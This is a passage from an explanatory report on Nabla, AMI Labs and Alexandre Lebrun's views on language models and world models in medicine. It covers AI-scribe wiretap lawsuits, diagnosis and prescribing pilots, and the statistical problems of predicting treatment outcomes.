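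De Marco (2025) reported in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* that the complaint also accuses Sharp of falsely documenting patients' consent. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the same allegation in a second California case, Stewart v. Kurien. Once the audio is gone, a disputed sentence in the note may be the only evidence that a doctor asked for consent aloud. A signed form is better evidence and does not require keeping a recording.

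Deleting audio quickly would be little defence against a proposed class action filed on 8 April 2026. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* reports that the two Californian health systems also used Abridge, allegedly without consent. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the plaintiffs place the violation "at the moment of interception", when the tool captures the live conversation, not only when someone later stores or uses it.

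A class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio concerns the reuse of recordings. Van Alstin reported in November 2026, in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, that the plaintiffs allege Abridge took recordings offsite and used them to improve its products. The parent who first sued claims that nobody mentioned the tool was on. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. The same month, O'Brien reported in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* on a Pennsylvania suit under that state's wiretapping law.

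These are allegations, and courts have had little time to test them in medical cases. Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in August that early rulings on wiretap claims against AI vendors had largely favoured plaintiffs, but that the litigation began with call-centre tools.

None of the published accounts of these suits names Nabla as a party. But Nabla's software also passes live conversations to an outside company, so a patient who had not consented could try the same interception claim. That patient would be more likely to sue the health system than Nabla, because the Sutter plaintiffs did not sue Abridge, and Nabla's 2025 agreement makes the customer guarantee that patients have consented wherever the law requires it. Its general terms also make the customer responsible for checking that the notes are accurate.

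## Diagnosis, treatment and autonomous agents: where he says language models fall short

In January 2026, soon after moving to AMI Labs, Lebrun gave his clearest account of where language models belong in medicine. Forbes' *Why Yann LeCun’s Startup Advanced Machine Intelligence Is Targeting Healthcare* paraphrases him as saying that they are good for ambient scribes such as Nabla's, for information support to clinicians and for finding patterns in images such as X-rays, but too inaccurate to be safe for other clinical uses. The article also reports that he was even more doubtful about autonomous agents, which carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. It quotes him as saying "it's just 1% or 5% of the problems", apparently meaning the share of healthcare's problems that current models can solve.

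Lebrun gave no figure for how accurate a model would have to be, so the boundary between suitable and unsuitable uses is hard to apply. The boundary also doesn't separate paperwork from medicine, because finding a tumour on an X-ray is part of diagnosing it. The software that reads images may not be a language model. MPR News noted in 2023 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a system in 2018 that screens eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, and that the system used a precursor of chatbot technology. In all the suitable uses, a clinician normally sees the output before treating the patient.

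### Diagnosis as the "easy part"

In his 2023 interview with Pear Healthcare Playbook, Lebrun called diagnosis the "easy part of the job", a view he had formed by talking to hundreds of physicians. The hard part, he said, was working out the treatment, following the patient up and keeping care consistent beyond a few consultations. He expected AI to help most there, by helping to carry out the treatment and check that the patient was reacting well, but he did not expect it to make the core medical decisions.

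Lebrun's two views mostly fit together, since in 2023 he was describing where AI would be most valuable and in 2026 where current models were accurate enough. The models may well be worst at the most valuable work.

His remedy changed, however. In 2023 he expected companies to move from notes to clinical tasks by fine-tuning open-source models, which means training them further on the company's own data. By 2026 he was looking to a different kind of model.

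The division of labour he proposed in 2023 is also hard to maintain. Suppose a software assistant asks a patient about a new blood pressure drug, and the patient mentions feeling dizzy. Choosing whether to wait, lower the dose or send the patient to hospital is a medical decision, but an assistant that passes every complaint to the doctor saves much less time.

### The plan for FDA certification

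Lebrun planned in 2023 to seek FDA certification, but Nabla's main announcements about AMI mention no certificate. In December 2025 Nabla said that AMI's technology would position it to become the first company to bring "FDA-certifiable" agents to healthcare. That is not an official status, since the FDA normally clears or approves medical devices rather than certifying them. In March 2026 Groll, Raison and Lebrun (2026) again wrote of a regulatory pathway that world models would open, in *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models*. Both announcements treat regulatory permission for agents as a future aim. They do not show that an application failed, since Lebrun had said that the simplest form of the scribe did not need certification.

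FDA permission would also leave the quality of the evidence uncertain. In December 2023 Lebrun joined LeCun and the cardiologist Eric Topol for a discussion summarised in Nabla's *AI in Healthcare* (2023). Topol criticised the lack of solid evidence behind many algorithms that the FDA had already cleared. LeCun said the answer lay in testing and clinical trials "more than explainability", the ability to say why a model reached a decision. The summary does not quote Lebrun on this point. Two years later, Nabla promised "auditable" decisions in its announcement, which did not mention clinical trials.

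### The three faults

In its December 2025 announcement, the company listed three weaknesses that make it difficult for language models to act autonomously: hallucinations, non-deterministic reasoning and limited handling of continuous data. Lebrun is quoted there as saying that "reliability, determinism, and simulation matter as much as linguistic intelligence", and that world models would complement language models.

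Hallucination is the most serious of these weaknesses, but other kinds of model also hallucinate. *Medical World Model*, an April 2026 review of the field, warns that software that simulates patients can produce detailed, plausible futures with no sound basis. Such errors may be harder to catch than a false sentence in a note. A doctor can check the sentence against what the patient said, but nobody can observe how a patient would have done on a drug they never took.

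A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, whether or not that output is correct. Suppose the right dose of a drug for people with weak kidneys is 15 mg, but an error in a deterministic system makes it recommend 50 mg. If a doctor enters the same patient 100 times, the system will recommend 50 mg every time. A second system that recommends 15 mg in 95 of those runs and 50 mg in the other five is less consistent but far more accurate.

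Determinism still has practical value because engineers can reproduce the first system's error and the hospital can work out which patients it affected. But varying output can also be a useful warning, as it was in *Careless Whisper*, when Whisper's two transcripts of a recording differed.

A developer does not need a world model to get repeatable output, since a language model at temperature zero already comes close. Nor does a world model have to predict a single future. *Medical world models* (2026), a separate review from June, gives the usual formula for one step of a prediction:

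p(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t))

This is the probability of each possible next state of the patient, given the present state *s* and the treatment *a*. Probabilities suit medicine because two patients with identical records can respond differently to the same drug. The software can calculate these probabilities the same way every time and still get them wrong.

The third weakness, handling continuous data, is a matter of degree. Language models process sequences of discrete symbols, so software must first convert a heart trace into symbols, which may lose detail. Summify's *What Big Tech Missed And How Startups Can Still Win*, a machine-written summary of an undated interview, reports that Lebrun thinks language models excel at mathematics, programming and language. He expects world models to do much better on noisy problems with long horizons. Yet X-rays are also continuous data, and he told Forbes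 that existing models were good at finding patterns in them.

### One patient and two drugs

Choosing a treatment also requires predicting what it will do, so fixing all three faults would not be enough. *Medical World Model* gives the example of a patient with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. The doctor can start with metformin, the older standard drug, or with a GLP-1 receptor agonist, a newer type of drug that also tends to reduce weight.

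A world model would first combine the patient's blood sugar, weight, kidney function and medication history into a compact description of the patient's state. It would then predict the next state under metformin, and keep predicting from each new state until it had covered, say, a year. A second run of this process, called a rollout, would start from the same patient but with the other drug. The doctor could then compare the two predicted years before prescribing.

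Errors can build up over a rollout. If the model overestimates blood sugar by 1% at each monthly step and the errors compound, its forecast for the end of the year will be about 13% too high (1.01^12 ≈ 1.13).

Software could also make the choice itself. In a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun described using a predictive model to work backwards from a desired result to the actions that would produce it, and gave treating patients as one application. But someone has to define that result, and patients may differ on whether losing weight is worth the nausea.

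The model would need data on what treatments do, which ordinary medical records do not directly provide. Doctors choose drugs for a reason, and the reason often affects the outcome as well. In this invented example, they give drug A mostly to mild cases and drug B mostly to severe ones:

| Patients with complications | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 180 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
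| Severe cases | 8 of 20 (40%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| All cases | 26 of 200 (13%) | 55 of 200 (27.5%) |

Drug B does better in both groups but has more than twice as many complications overall, because its patients were sicker. A model that learned only from the totals would recommend the wrong drug. The correction is to apply each drug's rates to the same mix of patients. If half are mild and half severe, the expected rates are:

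Drug A: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%

Drug B: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%

This is a one-step case of a method called the g-formula. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) notes that, for treatments that change over time, the g-formula closely resembles a world model's rollout. The g-formula works only if the records show how ill each patient was. If doctors chose drug B for patients who looked frail and never recorded the frailty, more records of the same kind would not remove the resulting bias.

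Checking the predictions is difficult too. Researchers can compare a forecast for one drug with the results of other patients who took it, but when the forecast compares two drugs, they can observe each patient's outcome on only one of them. *Medical World Model* therefore calls for randomised data, causal methods like the one above, or a test of whether the model reproduces the results of published trials.

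Few systems have come that far. The review found many that could describe a patient's state or forecast its course, and a few narrow ones that could simulate a given treatment. The developers of one of these, MeWM, which simulates how tumours respond, tested whether radiologists could tell its images from real ones. This shows that the images look realistic, but not that a particular patient's tumour would behave that way. Only one system in the review, a simulator for type 1 diabetes, had evidence from a randomised trial. The review's authors knew of no treatment planner that had been validated prospectively, meaning on new patients as their care unfolded. In July, *Medical world models in healthcare* likewise described the evidence as largely retrospective or based on simulations.

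### The boundary against the evidence of 2026

Language models have improved most clearly at diagnosis. In 2023 Marc Succi, a doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital, told NPR that ChatGPT diagnosed hypothetical cases at close to the level of a third- or fourth-year medical student. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science of its system MAI-DxO, which is built on language models. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI (2026) gives the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence*:

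| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Judged by average accuracy, this is strong evidence against Lebrun's exclusion of diagnosis. MAI-DxO was still wrong in about one case in five, far above the 1% error rate he had rejected in 2023, but the physicians were wrong in more than half. Neither meets a standard of near perfection, but there is a strong case for the AI if the standard is improving on the care patients would otherwise get.

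The percentages do not show how dangerous the wrong answers were, because a missed heart attack and a mislabelled rash each count as one error. Jonathan Chen, a clinician and AI researcher at Stanford, similarly distinguishes safety from accuracy in an interview with Stanford Medicine. The cases were also simulated, so no patient received treatment based on an answer. Topol had argued in 2023 that studies should compare AI alone with AI plus a physician, not with a physician alone. That comparison would better show whether supervision is necessary.

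Unsupervised use by patients looks much less promising. Offcall's *What Is a World Model?*, an early 2026 issue of a newsletter for physicians, mentions a Nature Medicine study in which performance fell sharply when the general public used language models as medical assistants. A model that diagnoses well from a complete case can still fail a patient who leaves out the important symptom or misunderstands the answer. The finding supports Lebrun's caution about chatbots for patients, but a world model would face the same difficulty if it depended on what patients reported.

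Utah has gone further and let AI prescribe. One company's system can renew nearly 200 common medications. In a second pilot, which began in October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

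If physicians found no dangerous mistake in 500 patients, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such mistakes, calculated as for Nabla's speech test, would still be about 0.6%. That is six times the 0.1% Lebrun refused to accept in a chatbot for patients, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 patients without a dangerous mistake. But a wrong acne cream is unlikely to do serious harm, so Utah could reasonably accept more uncertainty for acne creams than for heart drugs.

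Renewals can involve more serious drugs. Owais Durrani, an emergency physician, told Offcall that every week he sees patients who come in because they could not get a routine refill in time, but he objected to removing physicians from the decision because "a refill isn't always just a refill". The pilots show that a state is willing to allow some prescribing without a doctor approving it first, but evidence that this is safe will have to come from patients' outcomes.

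### Whether language models with checks could be enough

Nolla's pilot also suggests an alternative to Lebrun's plan. Developers could keep the language model but restrict its choices, have it consult reliable references and check its answers with ordinary software. In the example of the wrong dose, software that used a table of maximum doses for patients with weak kidneys would reject 50 mg, whichever kind of model had suggested it.

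The 2023 NPR report in which Lebrun appeared also described an early version of this approach. Glass Health's software drafted diagnoses and treatment plans with a chatbot that relied on a textbook written by clinicians. Dereck Paul, the company's co-founder, said doctors had to supervise the software as they would medical students.

Google's AMIE, a more ambitious system, pairs one language-model agent that talks to the patient with another that plans care using clinical guidelines. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) compared it with 21 primary care physicians on 100 multi-visit cases. Specialist physicians judged its management plans no worse overall than the doctors'. The patients were simulated, but this is the kind of work Lebrun had called the hard part in 2023.

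Language models might also learn some of what a world model is supposed to provide. *Future Querying* (2026) asks whether they can serve as implicit medical world models and cites earlier work that used them to forecast patients' health.

Lebrun's best reply would be that guidelines and dose limits mostly describe groups of patients. They can prevent an obvious mistake, but are often not enough to determine which of two acceptable drugs will work better for a particular person over the next year. Forecasting a patient's health from past records is not enough either, for the reason shown by drugs A and B. This is a real gap in current systems, but that does not mean AMI's models will fill it, and the 2026 reviews give little evidence that any model has.

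The disagreement is also narrower than it appears, because both Nabla and Lebrun expect the two kinds of model to work together. A language model that runs a patient simulator before suggesting a drug would fit their plans, and would also count as a language model using a tool.

### The partnership and the one-year estimate

Lebrun has a commercial interest in which medical uses are considered suitable for language models. The uses he considers suitable include Nabla's main product, and those he considers unsuitable are a market for AMI. The two companies also depend on each other. TechCrunch reported in *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup* that Nabla's board supported his move in exchange for "privileged access" to AMI's models, and Nabla calls the partnership exclusive. Microsoft has a similar interest in the success of its diagnostic system. These interests are a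 reason to give more weight to results that outsiders can check, though they do not make either side wrong.

In January 2026 Lebrun told Forbes that the first results Nabla could build into its product were "about one year" away. In July he gave TechCrunch an interview. *AMI Labs CEO Alexandre LeBrun avoids terms like AGI and superintelligence* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that AMI had no product and no timeline for launching one. The Wikipedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* says that the company did not expect to have a product to sell for around five years. These statements can all be true if Nabla tries an early component long before AMI sells anything itself. The one-year estimate runs until January 2027, so he has not yet missed it.

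AMI's recent published research has been in fields other than medicine. The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory*, updated in October 2026, describes new papers on robots, financial data and driving, but no health product. In one paper, using models that plan at several timescales raised the success rate on a simulated maze task from 18% to 73%. This is progress on predicting the effects of actions over longer periods, which a treatment model would also need to do.

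According to the summary of the July interview, Lebrun compared current AI in healthcare to a doctor without practical training. Practical experience is harder to provide in medicine than in a maze, where a simulated robot can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone. *Medical World Model* notes that consent and safety rule out experimenting on patients to improve a simulator. AMI and Nabla would have to learn mainly from treatments doctors had already chosen, or from properly run trials.
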